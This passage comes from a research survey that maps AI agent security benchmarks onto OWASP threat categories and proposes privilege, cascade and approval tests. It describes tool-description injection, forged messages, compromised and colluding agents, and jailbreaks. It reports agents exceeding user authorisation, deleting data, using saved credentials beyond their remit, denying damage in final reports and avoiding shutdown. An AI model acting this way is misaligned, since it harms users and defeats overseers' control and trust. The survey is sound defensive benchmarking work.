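Other benchmarks test whether an agent uses more authority than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice (2026)* gives the agent six tools for each task, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. Human reviewers discarded cases in which the ordinary tools couldn't do the job, so choosing a higher-privilege tool reflects a preference. The study covers eleven models and separates those that choose a higher-privilege tool immediately from those that switch to one too soon after an ordinary tool fails.

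*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection? (2026)* tested eight models on 544 scenarios from ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of this kind. Stating each tool's privilege level in its description cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Adding irrelevant information in the same format didn't help, so longer descriptions alone can't explain the improvement.

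These tests help apply the principle of least privilege, but under OWASP's rule they mostly belong to ASI02, because the agent already has permission to use the powerful tool and gains no new authority by choosing it.

#### Going beyond what the user asked

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, which tests whether agents stay within limits that users set in plain language. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's sensitive code there. Each task has a contract that lists the instruction, the criteria for finishing the job, and the actions that would exceed the user's authorisation. The test environment doesn't block those actions, so the scorer can detect whether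 the agent takes them.

Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. Ordinary pressures led to violations more often (23.5 per cent) than malicious instructions did (17.6 per cent). Agents that consulted the user before finishing had a lower violation rate than those that didn't (14.0 per cent against 21.6 per cent), although this doesn't prove that asking prevented violations. More reasoning effort made almost no difference to the overall rate.

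Most of these cases fit ASI03 poorly because the agent has the technical privilege to post on the forum and nobody has to impersonate anyone. As in the Replit case, the classification depends on whether "authorized" refers to the system's permissions or the user's wishes, and these cases seem to fit ASI02 or ASI10 better. AuthorizationBench's contracts are still a good model for the written record that a privilege test needs.

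#### Handing a request to a privileged agent

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the GitHub example. It is a set of simulated office workflows for testing groups of agents. In the delegation workflow, one agent passes a request from someone with few privileges to a second agent that can read restricted records. An inventory lists the fields the requester may receive, and the scorer checks whether the reply reveals anything else. If the requester's identity isn't passed along with the request, the second agent can't determine whose permissions apply. A company could fix this without changing the model by including the requester's permissions in every handoff.

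### What a complete privilege test needs

A complete test of ASI03 would combine several identities, delegation between agents, credentials that expire, and a log of who granted which permission to whom, for what task and until when. SudoBench has several identities and a permission list, AuthorizationBench has written contracts, and EAIR has delegation. Expiry is the least well covered. SudoBench keeps each permission list fixed for the whole session, and AuthorizationBench puts no access controls on the forbidden actions, so neither can show what an agent does when a permission lapses.

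Credential expiry matters because an agent can keep a credential in memory after finishing the task that needed it. The Top 10 (Sotiropoulos et al.) lists this as a risk under ASI03 and recommends limiting permissions to one task and a set time, and authorising each action.

The GitHub example could become a test of all four features. In this hypothetical test, an assistant receives a token for one task and hands part of the work to a second agent. Later, someone asks the second agent to make a repository public. The test would vary whether that person is allowed to change the repository and whether the token is still valid.

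| Requester has permission | Token is still valid | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Make the change |
| No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Request a new token |
| No | No | Refuse |

The second row is a confused deputy case, which an agent would fail if it checked only whether the token works. Refusing everything would fail the first row. In the third row, GitHub would reject the old token, so the danger is that the agent looks for another one in its memory or files. The scorer should check every credential the agent tries against the log, including failed attempts. It should also record whether the model refused or the software blocked the call, so that a company knows which one it is relying on.

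### Tampered tools

A test for ASI04 has to specify which component the attacker changed and when the change takes effect. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface (2026)* divides attacks on an agent's tools into discovery, implementation and invocation, which are roughly when the agent finds a tool, when the tool's code runs, and when the agent calls it. Three benchmarks built around MCP cover much of this range.

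MCPTox (2025) concentrates on discovery, when the agent reads tool descriptions before deciding what to call. It hides instructions in a malicious tool's description. The agent may then use a genuine tool to carry them out, so the malicious tool never has to run. The benchmark has 1,312 cases built on 45 real servers. Attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1-mini 72.8 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model tested, but still in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. Attacks can fail without a refusal, because an agent may ignore the instructions or fail to carry them out. Both models are now old.

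MCP Security Bench (2025) tests agents from the choice of a tool to the handling of its reply. It runs about 2,000 attack cases, covering 12 types of attack, with real tools. Some malicious tools have names that resemble a trusted tool's. Others request information they don't need, or return a false error message that leads the agent into a harmful step. Of the nine models tested, those better at using tools tended to be more vulnerable, as in the early AgentDojo results.

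MCP-SafetyBench (2025) has 20 types of attack, divided between the server, the user and the host, which is the program that connects the model to its tools. Its tasks use real servers in five areas, including finance and web search. Models differed widely in how well they resisted the attacks, and they became more vulnerable as tasks grew longer and involved more servers. Tampering doesn't have to include an instruction. For example, an attacker could change the company in a request for a share price, so that the agent reports Tesla's price as another company's.

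Under OWASP's rule, the code depends on whether the tool was malicious at its source, so none of the three benchmarks should have all its cases counted under ASI04 without a check. The table applies that rule, but its codes are an interpretation.

| Test case | What the attacker controls | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious tool's description tells the agent to read a private file with a genuine tool | The malicious tool | ASI04, then ASI02 |
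| A fake tool copies a trusted tool's name | The fake tool | ASI04 |
| A malicious tool returns a false error to get more data | The malicious tool | ASI04 |
| A genuine search tool returns a web page with a hidden instruction | The web page | ASI01, then ASI02 |
| A user asks the agent to do harm with a genuine tool | The request | Not ASI04 |

By this rule, all of MCPTox falls under ASI04, and the cases where the agent misuses a genuine tool also fall under ASI02. Most of MCP Security Bench falls under ASI04 too, except for attacks hidden in material that an untampered tool retrieves. MCP-SafetyBench needs the most sorting because its user-side attacks don't involve a tampered component.

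Chen and colleagues write that no current benchmark tests supply-chain compromise, but these three benchmarks predate their review, and Agent Security Bench, one of the ten they examined, adds attackers' tools to the agent's toolkit. Their criticism is stronger for the earlier step of deciding whether to install a tool. Eleven of the 12 defences they reviewed control how agents use tools, but only one addresses where components come from, and only in part. A test of installation could offer an agent's software two tools with identical descriptions, one with a valid signature from its publisher and one without, and check which it loads.

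The MCP benchmarks also test only part of the supply chain. OWASP's definition of T17 includes models, software libraries and the systems developers use to build agents, as well as outdated components. An agent could resist every poisoned tool description in MCPTox and still run on a tampered library. A coverage matrix should therefore name the component each benchmark tests next to its ASI04 mark.

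## Agent-to-agent messages, cascading failures and human over-trust

Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) and Cascading Failures (ASI08) need at least two agents, whereas a tampered tool can do damage through one. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) needs a person who takes the harmful action. Most benchmarks contain one agent and no person, so they can't test these three categories, even with more test cases.

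Agent research in general has the same bias. Shahriar and colleagues found that most of the systems in their survey still use a single agent. Protections against "prompt infection", in which a malicious instruction copies itself from one agent to the next, were among the rarest defences.

### Forged messages and compromised agents

A benchmark with several agents doesn't necessarily test the messages between them. Suppose a purchasing agent tells a payment agent to pay a supplier 500 dollars. If an attacker changes the amount to 5,000 on the way, or sends a message in the purchasing agent's name, the case belongs under ASI07. If the attacker has taken over the purchasing agent itself, the message is genuine, so the case fits Rogue Agents (ASI10, or T13 on the older list) better.

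The two cases need different defences. OWASP recommends cryptographic authentication for messages between agents, which lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. That would catch the forged message and the changed amount, but not the compromised purchasing agent, whose messages carry a valid signature. A company that saw an ASI07 mark next to a test of compromised agents could wrongly conclude that the benchmark had tested message security.

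Four multi-agent benchmarks show how much designs vary. The figures for BAD-ACTS, AgentLeak and SafeAgents come from the survey by Li and colleagues, and the codes are an interpretation.

#### TAMAS

*TAMAS* (2025) has 300 attack scenarios and 100 harmless ones in healthcare, law, finance, education and news, with 211 tools for the agents to use. It tested ten models in three arrangements of agents, using the common frameworks AutoGen and CrewAI, and found the groups highly vulnerable in every arrangement. Including harmless scenarios makes it possible to combine safety and usefulness in one score, which few multi-agent benchmarks do.

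The six attack types include impersonation, the takeover of a single agent, and collusion between agents. Takeover and collusion fit ASI10. Impersonation is closer to ASI07 than anything else in the four benchmarks, but it fits only when the attacker poses as another agent in a message. A user who falsely claims to be a manager would fall under Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03). If the 300 scenarios were split evenly between the six types, at most about 50 would count towards ASI07.

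#### BAD-ACTS

In BAD-ACTS, one agent in a multi-agent system is compromised from the start and tries to get the others to carry out harmful actions. The benchmark has 188 examples of such actions in 17 categories and tests five agent systems with eight models. Attack success ranged from 3 per cent, for Qwen3 in a system where agents debate, to 53 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models were often more vulnerable than smaller ones, and warning the agents about a possible adversary barely helped.

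The lowest and highest figures come from different models, so comparing them can't show how much debate protects a group. The benchmark tests a compromised group member (ASI10) but not ASI07, because nobody interferes with messages in transit.

#### AgentLeak

AgentLeak checks for private data in messages between agents, in shared memory and in the inputs that agents send to tools. It has 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In 4,979 valid runs from five models, the leakage rate was 68.8 per cent for messages between agents and 68.9 per cent for the system as a whole. An audit of only the final output would have missed 41.7 per cent of the violations.

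That is a strong argument for inspecting internal messages, but it is mostly evidence about leakage. An agent that sends another agent more information than the recipient needs has leaked data, even if the channel between them is secure. ASI07 would require someone to intercept the message. AgentLeak classifies attacks into 32 kinds, some of which may involve interception or forgery, so anyone mapping the benchmark to ASI07 would have to check each one.

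MAGPIE, a related benchmark of 200 collaborative tasks, shows that agents can leak information even when no one attacks them. Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed up to 50.7 per cent of the sensitive information in the tasks, despite explicit instructions not to.

#### SafeAgents

SafeAgents runs four existing benchmarks (AgentHarm, Agent Security Bench, SafeArena and RedCode) on five arrangements of agents. On RedCode, which tests whether agents run dangerous code, attacks succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time against a single agent and 83.7 per cent of the time against a group under a central coordinator. Because the test stayed the same, this is decent evidence that dividing work between agents can make a system less safe.

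The attacks, however, come from single-agent benchmarks and include no forged agent-to-agent messages or compromised peer agents. In a coverage matrix, SafeAgents should get the codes of the four benchmarks it borrows from, with a note that it also varies the number and arrangement of agents.

The table adds the other five multi-agent benchmarks from the same survey.

| Benchmark | What goes wrong | Closest code (interpretation) |
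|---|---|---|
| TAMAS | Attackers impersonate, take over or coordinate agents, among other attacks | ASI10; ASI07 if they impersonate an agent |
| BAD-ACTS | A compromised agent manipulates the others | ASI10 |
| AgentLeak | Agents expose private data inside the system | None of its own |
| MAGPIE | Agents reveal private data with no attacker | None of its own |
| SafeAgents | Groups of agents face attacks written for single agents | As for the four source benchmarks |
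| PsySafe | A harmful personality planted in one agent affects the group | ASI10; ASI08 in part |
| MultiAgentFraudBench, ColludeBench, Colosseum | Agents collude | ASI10 |

#### What a test of ASI07 would look like

A proper ASI07 test could use the purchasing example. The researcher would send the payment agent a genuine instruction, an altered one, a forged one and a replayed one, and check which payments went through. In a replay, the attacker records a genuine instruction and sends it again, so its content is correct but the supplier gets paid twice.

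Such a test would measure the surrounding software more than the model, because even a careful model can't tell whether the purchasing agent wrote 500 or 5,000 dollars if both amounts are plausible. Evaluators should report whether message authentication was switched on. They should also test the genuine instruction, to catch a payment agent that rejects everything. Adding a compromised purchasing agent as a fifth case would show the limits of authentication, since its messages should pass every check.

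### Measuring how far a failure spreads

Adversa AI, a security company, quotes OWASP's definition of ASI08 as requiring "measurable fan-out or systemic impact beyond the original breach". Fan-out is the number of further agents, sessions or workflows that a fault reaches. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson for developers, has the same requirement.

Most memory tests fall outside ASI08 because it requires fan-out. The earlier example of a false bank account, for instance, ends in a single wrong payment. ASI08 would apply if the same false entry misled every agent in a finance department.

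By this standard, BAD-ACTS falls short, because one manipulated agent is enough for its attack to succeed. PsySafe comes closer. It gives one or more agents a harmful personality, sets the group one of 859 tasks, and checks whether the other agents start to behave dangerously too. Under one of the attacks, the rate of dangerous behaviour reached 98 to 100 per cent, even on harmless tasks. Filters on the initial prompt mostly missed the problem, because the dangerous content only emerged as the agents talked. These results all come from GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. PsySafe also reports a single rate for the group, which doesn't show how many agents joined in or how far they were from the first one, so it deserves only a partial mark.

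Li and colleagues write that no benchmark yet tests cascading failures between agents, but their survey includes PsySafe, which seems to be a counterexample. Their sentence ends by referring to production deployments, so they may have meant only that nobody had tested cascades in realistic systems. That would be correct, since all nine multi-agent benchmarks run in sandboxes.

*CASPIAN* (2026), which presents a monitor for detecting cascades as they happen, seems to disagree with them more directly. It says that TAMAS, AgentLAB and another benchmark, ACIArena, expose long-running injection attacks and the cascading compromise of agents. But it criticises existing work for describing cascades mainly through the outcome of an attack, odd-looking individual messages or the fixed structure of the group. An attack can spread during a test without the scorer measuring the spread, so a benchmark's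 place in a coverage matrix depends on whether its scorer counts the agents affected. ACIArena would need checking on that point.

#### Later tests of spreading errors

Two projects that came after Li and colleagues' search do measure how failures spread, although the failures are wrong answers. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes tests in which agents pass responses along a chain. Its main experiments have 250 runs with two agents and 250 with three, for a total of 1,250 responses, and further tests use chains of five and seven agents. In some runs, the researchers plant a false claim and record whether each later agent corrects, weakens, preserves or amplifies it. They also calculate a recovery rate and an amplification factor, which come close to what OWASP's definition requires.

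Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, introduce ErrPropBench-10, which has ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks. They tested three Qwen models in six multi-agent workflows. Their method measures how each agent responds to a mistake it receives and uses this to predict how much the mistake will damage the system's final answer. When test conditions were ranked by damage, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a standard regression. If the method also worked for agents with tools, a company could find the most vulnerable part of a workflow without testing every possible fault.

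That condition may well not hold, because a wrong answer to a reasoning question doesn't lock anyone out of an account. These tests fit Cascading Hallucination Attacks (T5) quite well, at least where someone plants the false claim, but they cover only part of ASI08 because they include the spread but not the systemic impact.

### A small cascade test

A cascade test with real consequences can be small. The hypothetical one below extends Sotiropoulos's example of a false security alert. A detection agent reports that harmless traffic is an attack, and the alert passes along a chain of four agents. Each can act on it and send it on, or stop it. The researcher plants the same false alert in every run, so any differences come from the agents further down the chain.

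Suppose each agent that receives the alert acts on it 80 per cent of the time. In 100 runs, the triage agent would act in about 80, the firewall agent in 80 per cent of those, and so on. Suppose the researcher then adds a checkpoint after the triage agent that stops three-quarters of false alerts. The table shows how many runs out of 100 would reach each harmful action, and all the numbers are invented.

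| Agent | Harmful action | No checkpoint | With checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Declares an emergency | 80 | 80 |
| Firewall | Blocks customers | 64 | 16 |
| Accounts | Locks out staff | 51 | 13 |
| Servers | Shuts down the payment system | 41 | 10 |

The main score is the average number of agents that act on the false alert. If q is the chance that an agent acts on an alert it receives, and c is the chance that the checkpoint stops a false one, the two averages are

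without a checkpoint: q + q² + q³ + q⁴ = 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.41 ≈ 2.4

with a checkpoint: q + (1 − c)(q² + q³ + q⁴) = 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.56 ≈ 1.2

Moving the checkpoint ahead of the triage agent would reduce the average to about 0.6, because it would then protect all four agents.

OWASP's wording, as quoted by Adversa AI, sets no minimum for fan-out, so the researcher has to choose one in advance. If a cascade is defined as at least two agents acting, the checkpoint cuts the number of cascades from 64 to 16.

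The average also depends on how the agents are connected. If the triage agent sent the alert to the other three at the same time, the average without a checkpoint would be 0.8 + 3 × 0.64, or about 2.7. A benchmark that used only chains would not measure this effect.

The formula assumes that every agent decides independently, which is unlikely. Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, and an agent may trust an alert more because two others have already acted on it. *CASPIAN* lists this "consensus inertia" among the causes of system-wide failure. Researchers should therefore run the whole chain and count the failures, instead of testing one agent and multiplying its failure rate.

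#### Checking that the checkpoint helps

A checkpoint that blocked every alert would almost eliminate cascades but leave the company defenceless, so the test needs runs with a real attack. If each of the four agents acts on a real alert 95 per cent of the time, all four respond in about 81 runs out of 100. If the checkpoint wrongly stops a tenth of real alerts, that falls to 73. The company can then decide whether reducing false shutdowns of the payment system from 41 to 10 justifies losing eight responses to real attacks.

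The checkpoint also has to examine the original traffic. If it reads only the triage agent's confident report of an attack, it has no better evidence than the agents it is supposed to protect. Having agents check one another's summaries has the same weakness.

Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose a way to enforce such a check. A program reads a record of the run and tests it against written rules, for example that a verification step must come within a set number of steps before any action with outside effects. The program can then point to the first step that broke a rule. They also propose a measure of how far unsupported claims influence later steps:

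propagated share = unsupported claims that later steps rely on ÷ all claims

For example, the system's final incident report might contain ten claims, four of them without evidence. If only one of those four, that the traffic was an attack, led to later actions, the propagated share is 0.1. The share would be the same whether the claim misled one agent or all four, so it can't replace the count of agents, but it still helps find which claim caused the trouble. Paduraru and colleagues report no experiments with the framework, so their paper doesn't show how well it works.

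### When a person takes the harmful action

To test ASI09, a researcher needs someone for the agent to mislead. Benchmarks usually leave people out or simulate them. LITMUS, for example, simulates a user who says yes whenever the agent asks for confirmation. A simulated user can show whether an agent asks before acting, but not whether a real person would have noticed that the request was dangerous.

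Without such tests, public incidents offer some evidence. *The Agent Incident Registry* labels each record by who or what took the decisive step. In 36 of the 487 records, a person acted on an AI's output, and 31 of those (86 per cent) involved real harm. Where the agent itself acted, the share was 33 per cent (124 of 380 records). The 36 records in which a person acted are the closest in the registry to ASI09, but ASI09 also requires that the person relied on the output too much, which the label does not show.

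The share of records with real harm is more than twice as high when a person takes the last step. This doesn't show that people make agents more dangerous, because the registry contains only events that someone published. Suppose people act on agents' output a million times and 100 of those actions end in harm. If 31 of the harmful cases and five harmless ones become public, the registry would show harm in 86 per cent of its records, while the actual rate would be 0.01 per cent.

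Another problem with the comparison to agents that act alone is how the events became public. Security researchers publish many vulnerabilities before anyone gets hurt. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 242 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only three of those involved real harm. Hardly anyone publishes the equivalent for human error. At most six of the 36 human records can be disclosures or demonstrations, a limit inferred from the registry's list of the few disclosures and demonstrations that involved real harm. One of the six is a research demonstration that counts as real harm because it led to more than 30,000 genuine downloads and use in company repositories.

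The registry contains even less evidence on whether human approval prevents harm. Only 25 of the 336 agent records involve a system in which an important action needed explicit confirmation. Of these, 23 are disclosures or demonstrations with no real harm, and the other two involved harm. Data like this almost never includes cases where a reviewer stopped harm, because the news rarely covers an employee rejecting a bad request.

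#### What people see when they approve

Incidents and the design of approval screens can both suggest what to test. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* gives several examples of requests that look safer than they are. "Update customer record" might hide a direct change to a live database. "Schedule follow-up emails" might set off five tools, one of which searches 50,000 customer records. With several agents, each screen may show only that agent's tools, so nobody sees the whole sequence. The paper presents these as threats and has no data from participants, so it can't show how often people are fooled.

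An experiment could test whether an agent's explanations lead people to approve harmful requests. Participants would review a series of requests from an agent, most of them harmless and a few harmful. Half would see only a plain list of what each request would do, and the other half would also see a confident explanation written by the agent. If participants approved 20 per cent of the harmful requests with the list alone and 50 per cent with the explanation added, the explanation would account for the 30-percentage-point difference, and the other 20 points would be mistakes that people make without it.

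Without the plain list, a researcher might attribute all 50 per cent to misplaced trust. The experiment also needs the harmless requests to distinguish an explanation that makes people approve more of everything from one that makes harmful requests in particular look safe. Participants should be people who do this kind of work, since a database administrator might recognise a misleading description that would fool a student.

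The agent's explanation could be wrong because of an attacker or because the agent made a mistake. An experiment using the agent's own mistakes would count towards ASI09 under the registry's rule, but not towards Human Manipulation (T15), which requires an attacker.

### Overwhelmed reviewers, exhausted resources and missing records

Three threats on the older list are hard to test for similar reasons. Testing Overwhelming Human in the Loop (T10) also requires a person. Resource Overload (T4) and Repudiation and Untraceability (T8) can be tested without one, but the harm from T4 lies in the total resources a run uses and the harm from T8 lies in the records it leaves behind, and most scorers check neither.

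#### Overwhelmed reviewers (T10)

In T10, the reviewer gets too many requests to read properly, whereas ASI09 involves a person believing a misleading request. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* points out that a workflow with five agents can turn one operation into five approval requests, and that an attacker can wait for a busy period before slipping in a dangerous request.

The experiment on explanations could test this too if the researcher varied the number of requests, say 10 an hour for some participants and 100 for others. Both groups would have to see the same harmful requests, because otherwise the busier group might have a lower detection rate only because its cases were harder.

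Part of T10 can be tested without people. Some approval systems carry out an action automatically if nobody responds in time. The same paper describes an attacker who submits a request on a Friday to a system with a two-hour limit, so the action goes ahead before anyone looks at it on Monday. A researcher can test this by leaving a request unanswered and checking what the software does. The safe default is to reject the request. OWASP also recommends automating low-risk decisions and saving human attention for risky ones. To test that, a researcher could flood the system with trivial requests and check whether a dangerous one still reaches a person.

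#### Exhausted resources (T4)

Earlier sections described several tests of T4, including tools that trap an agent in needless repetition. Groups of agents can also waste resources when two agents hand a task back and forth indefinitely, even if neither one does anything unusual.

Paduraru and colleagues suggest detecting this by counting the work that remains. One version adds up unfinished subtasks, pending approvals and active retries, so a system with three subtasks, one approval and two retries scores 6. If the score doesn't fall within a set number of steps and the run hasn't ended, the program reports that the system is stuck.

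This would catch the two agents that keep passing a task back and forth. It could miss an agent that makes slow progress at very high cost, because its score would still drop occasionally. A T4 test therefore also needs a spending limit like the one suggested earlier for the injection suites.

The way an attack wastes resources affects which threat code it gets. OWASP lists an attack that traps an agent in endless self-analysis under Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation (T6), not Resource Overload (T4). A test of that attack could reasonably count towards both, T6 because of how the attack works and T4 because of the damage it does.

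#### Missing records (T8)

T8 is unusual because it can arise even when an agent does everything right. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker alters a financial system's records to hide unauthorised transactions. In another, a company in a regulated industry has such incomplete logs that nobody can establish whether its agent followed the rules. The second can happen without an attack or any harmful action.

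The ACE corpus covers the first kind of scenario in a few sessions. For the second kind, a researcher could run a group of agents on ordinary tasks and keep a complete record that the company's software can't access. An investigator would then try to work out from the company's logs alone which agent took each action, on whose authority and why. The score would be the share of actions the investigator traced correctly.

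For example, if the agents took 50 actions and the investigator could trace 35, the score would be 70 per cent. Which actions are missing matters more than the overall score, so the test should report payments, deletions and permission changes separately. One untraceable payment could make fraud impossible to prove, whereas fifteen untraceable file searches would be a nuisance. The test should also include tasks that several agents work on at once, which make it harder to establish who did what.

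## Benchmark harm categories with no security counterpart

Some benchmarks test for harms that seem out of place on a security list, such as an agent accidentally wiping a database or a household robot starting a fire. However, OWASP's lists have room for many accidents as well as attacks. Whether a harm fits an OWASP category depends more on who gets hurt than on whether anyone attacked the agent.

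### Accidents on OWASP's lists

OWASP's material can be read to include ambiguous instructions under ASI02, deleted production data under ASI05, and drift that no attacker caused under ASI10. In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe ASI10 as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

OWASP's older list illustrates T7 with agents that trade on inside information, lie to a person to get past a CAPTCHA, or change their own availability targets to avoid being shut down. Nobody attacks the agent in these scenarios. Another scenario describes a military drone that treats its operator's abort command as an obstacle. It is weaker evidence because the US Air Force officer who told the story in 2023 later said it was a thought experiment.

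*The Agent Incident Registry* (AIR) shows that mappers can apply OWASP's ASI codes to accidents. Of its 487 records, 92 are failures that no adversary triggered. A real party suffered harm in 87 of these, almost half of the 184 records with real harm. Kumar and colleagues marked only 36 of the 487 records as outside OWASP's scope, so at least 56 of the 92 accidents have an ASI code.

The figure of 92 overstates the evidence about language model agents, though. Subtracting AIR's subtotals shows that 44 of these records involve robots, vehicles and other physical machines that don't run on generative models. In 38, a generative AI agent took the decisive step, and 34 of those involved real harm. In the other 10, the AI system did not take that step. Of the 81 records in which a generative agent acted and did real harm, 34 (42 per cent) had no attacker.

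### Incidents rebuilt without an attacker

ROGUE-AI, the project in which Wang and colleagues recreated the Replit deletion, gives a much higher share. They collected 253 incidents reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and kept the 199 they could verify and in which the agent's own choice led to the harm. In 72 of these, the harm happened in real use, and 62 of the 72 (86 per cent) had no attacker.

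The two studies count different things. Wang and colleagues put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group and leave out agents with malicious owners, while AIR counts both. Both studies also depend on what people chose to report, so neither can show what share of all agent failures are accidents.

Of 89 attacks that security researchers demonstrated on real products, 88 had an adversary and 76 used prompt injection. Only two of the 72 incidents in real use did. A benchmark modelled on published attacks will therefore miss most of the harm in ROGUE-AI's catalogue, even though OWASP's list has categories for it. The table shows the four most common causes of the 72 incidents, and its codes are an interpretation.

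| Cause | What goes wrong | Incidents | Closest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent acts on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 23 | ASI02 |
| Unchecked authority | The agent takes a drastic step that would normally need approval or a limit | 21 | ASI02; ASI03 if it uses inherited credentials |
| Goal overreach | The agent leaves the scope of its task | 10 | ASI10 |
| Instruction disregard | The agent breaks an explicit rule from its user | 7 | ASI10; ASI02 on a technical reading of "authorized" |

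Even ASI03 can apply without an attacker. Wang and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that got into Australian health portals, which led to an official investigation in September 2026. When they recreated the incident, agents used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs but none of the 30 control runs. AIR's rule for ASI03 includes inherited privileges and doesn't mention an attacker.

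#### How often current models repeat the accidents

Wang and colleagues built 108 reconstructions of 96 incidents. Each reconstruction places a hazard in an ordinary task, and nearly all have a control without it. The table gives the share of hazard runs that ended in harm.

| Model | No attacker | Planted instructions | Malicious components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
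| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

Across all the reconstructions, each model did harm in at most 1 per cent of control runs, so the hazards explain nearly all of the difference. As Wang and colleagues emphasise, accidents caused more harm than planted instructions for all five models, but the gap is 26 percentage points for Claude and only one for DeepSeek. Malicious components did more harm than either, though some of those cases measure the component more than the agent. In two of them, a malicious mail server copies every message, so an agent does harm by sending any email.

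Whether an agent failed depended far more on the situation than on the model. Differences between reconstructions explained 75 per cent of the variation in harm, and differences between models explained 2 per cent. For example, two finished coding products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, each did harm in 3 of 30 runs on ten incidents involving destructive actions, and all of those runs were in the same reconstruction. In that reconstruction, the agent copies files that are empty placeholders for photos stored in iCloud, then deletes the originals. Testing for accidents in depth therefore requires many different hazards, because testing a hundred variations on a deleted database would reveal little about whether an agent would lose the photos.

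#### Why filters don't help

Like the deleted contracts folder described earlier, these accidents involve no injected prompt for a filter to detect. The agents in ROGUE-AI mostly failed to recognise that an ordinary step was dangerous. In 64 of 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent had already read a tool output that revealed the hazard. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard.

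Wang and colleagues then tried several kinds of reminder on the reconstructions that each model failed most often, where harm had occurred in 85 to 98 per cent of runs. When a note after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence, such as the loss of the production database, harm fell to 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62 per cent for the other models. Repeating the user's rule left harm at 67 to 80 per cent, and a neutral note of the same length left it at 83 to 98 per cent.

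The warning works only if someone already knows about the hazard, so it is more useful for diagnosis than as a general defence. It also didn't always help. In 22 of 49 harmful runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model detected the hazard but continued, and no single change to the test reliably prevented this.

#### What accident tests need

Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the environment, the agent's permissions and its recovery from errors, with no attacker-supplied content. A researcher could give an email agent a much longer inbox, connect a test suite to live data, leave the browser signed in to an account with broad permissions, or make a software update fail halfway. Wang and colleagues add that researchers should name the incident behind each case, include a matched control and check for harm in the environment itself. Checking the environment matters because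 Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the damage in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

Some benchmarks already test for harm without an adversary, but there are too few of them. Wang and colleagues list OverEager-Gen, BLIND-ACT, AutoElicit and OS-BLIND as benchmarks that use harmless tasks to provoke harm, and SABER and OSGuard as benchmarks that inspect the project or desktop afterwards. OpenAgentSafety also includes users with harmless intentions, but it mixes them with malicious ones, so its unsafe rates of 50 to 86 per cent can't be used as accident rates. Anyone mapping benchmark coverage would need its results for harmless requests alone before counting it as a test without an adversary.

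### Harm that the user asks for

AgentHarm covers 11 categories of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes all 11 as cases of an adversary using an agent against other people.

AIR's rule for ASI10 (Rogue Agents) includes agents that an adversary operates, which makes sense when a company offers an agent to the public. If a customer gets a travel agency's booking agent to write phishing emails, the agent is acting outside its intended function of booking trips and exposing the agency to complaints and lawsuits. OWASP's older list also offers some support, because its suggested defences against T7 include training models "to recognize and refuse harmful tasks", which AgentHarm measures.

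But a fraudster can also set up their own agent. That agent is doing what its owner intended, so "rogue" is the wrong word for it. Filing it under ASI10 would group an agent that obeys too readily with agents that have stopped obeying. Training a model to follow its operator more closely might fix the disobedience but make the excessive obedience worse.

In a coverage matrix, it is safer to leave plain harmful requests uncoded unless the test specifies an owner whose rules the user is breaking. A mapper who follows AIR should mark these cases separately within ASI10, which is possible because AIR records "misuse" as a trigger type alongside the OWASP code.

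Jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, fit OWASP's wording better. The longer entry for T7 describes attackers who exploit a model's tendency to bypass constraints, and a user with a jailbreak attacks the model's safeguards. AgentHarm tests harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed 48 to 55 per cent of the harmful tasks when asked directly and 73 per cent with a jailbreak. On this reading, only the 73 per cent figure is a result for T7, although the tasks are the same. Both figures are old, and the newer models compared earlier varied widely on the same benchmark.

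### Physical hazards

SafeAgentBench puts a language model in charge of a simulated household robot and tests whether it avoids dangerous actions. A typical dangerous request would be to heat food in a metal bowl in the microwave.

OWASP's threats document covers agents built on language models and doesn't exclude those that control machines. Its codes describe mechanisms, which can be the same in a kitchen as in an office. The microwave is a legitimate tool that the robot has permission to use but uses unsafely, so the case meets AIR's evidence rule for ASI02. If the request came from a recipe that an attacker had tampered with, ASI01 would also apply.

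AIR also assigns OWASP codes to some physical failures. It contains 44 records of physical machines without generative AI, and at most 36 of them can be among the records it places outside OWASP's scope. At least eight therefore have a code, so a record isn't excluded just because the harm is physical.

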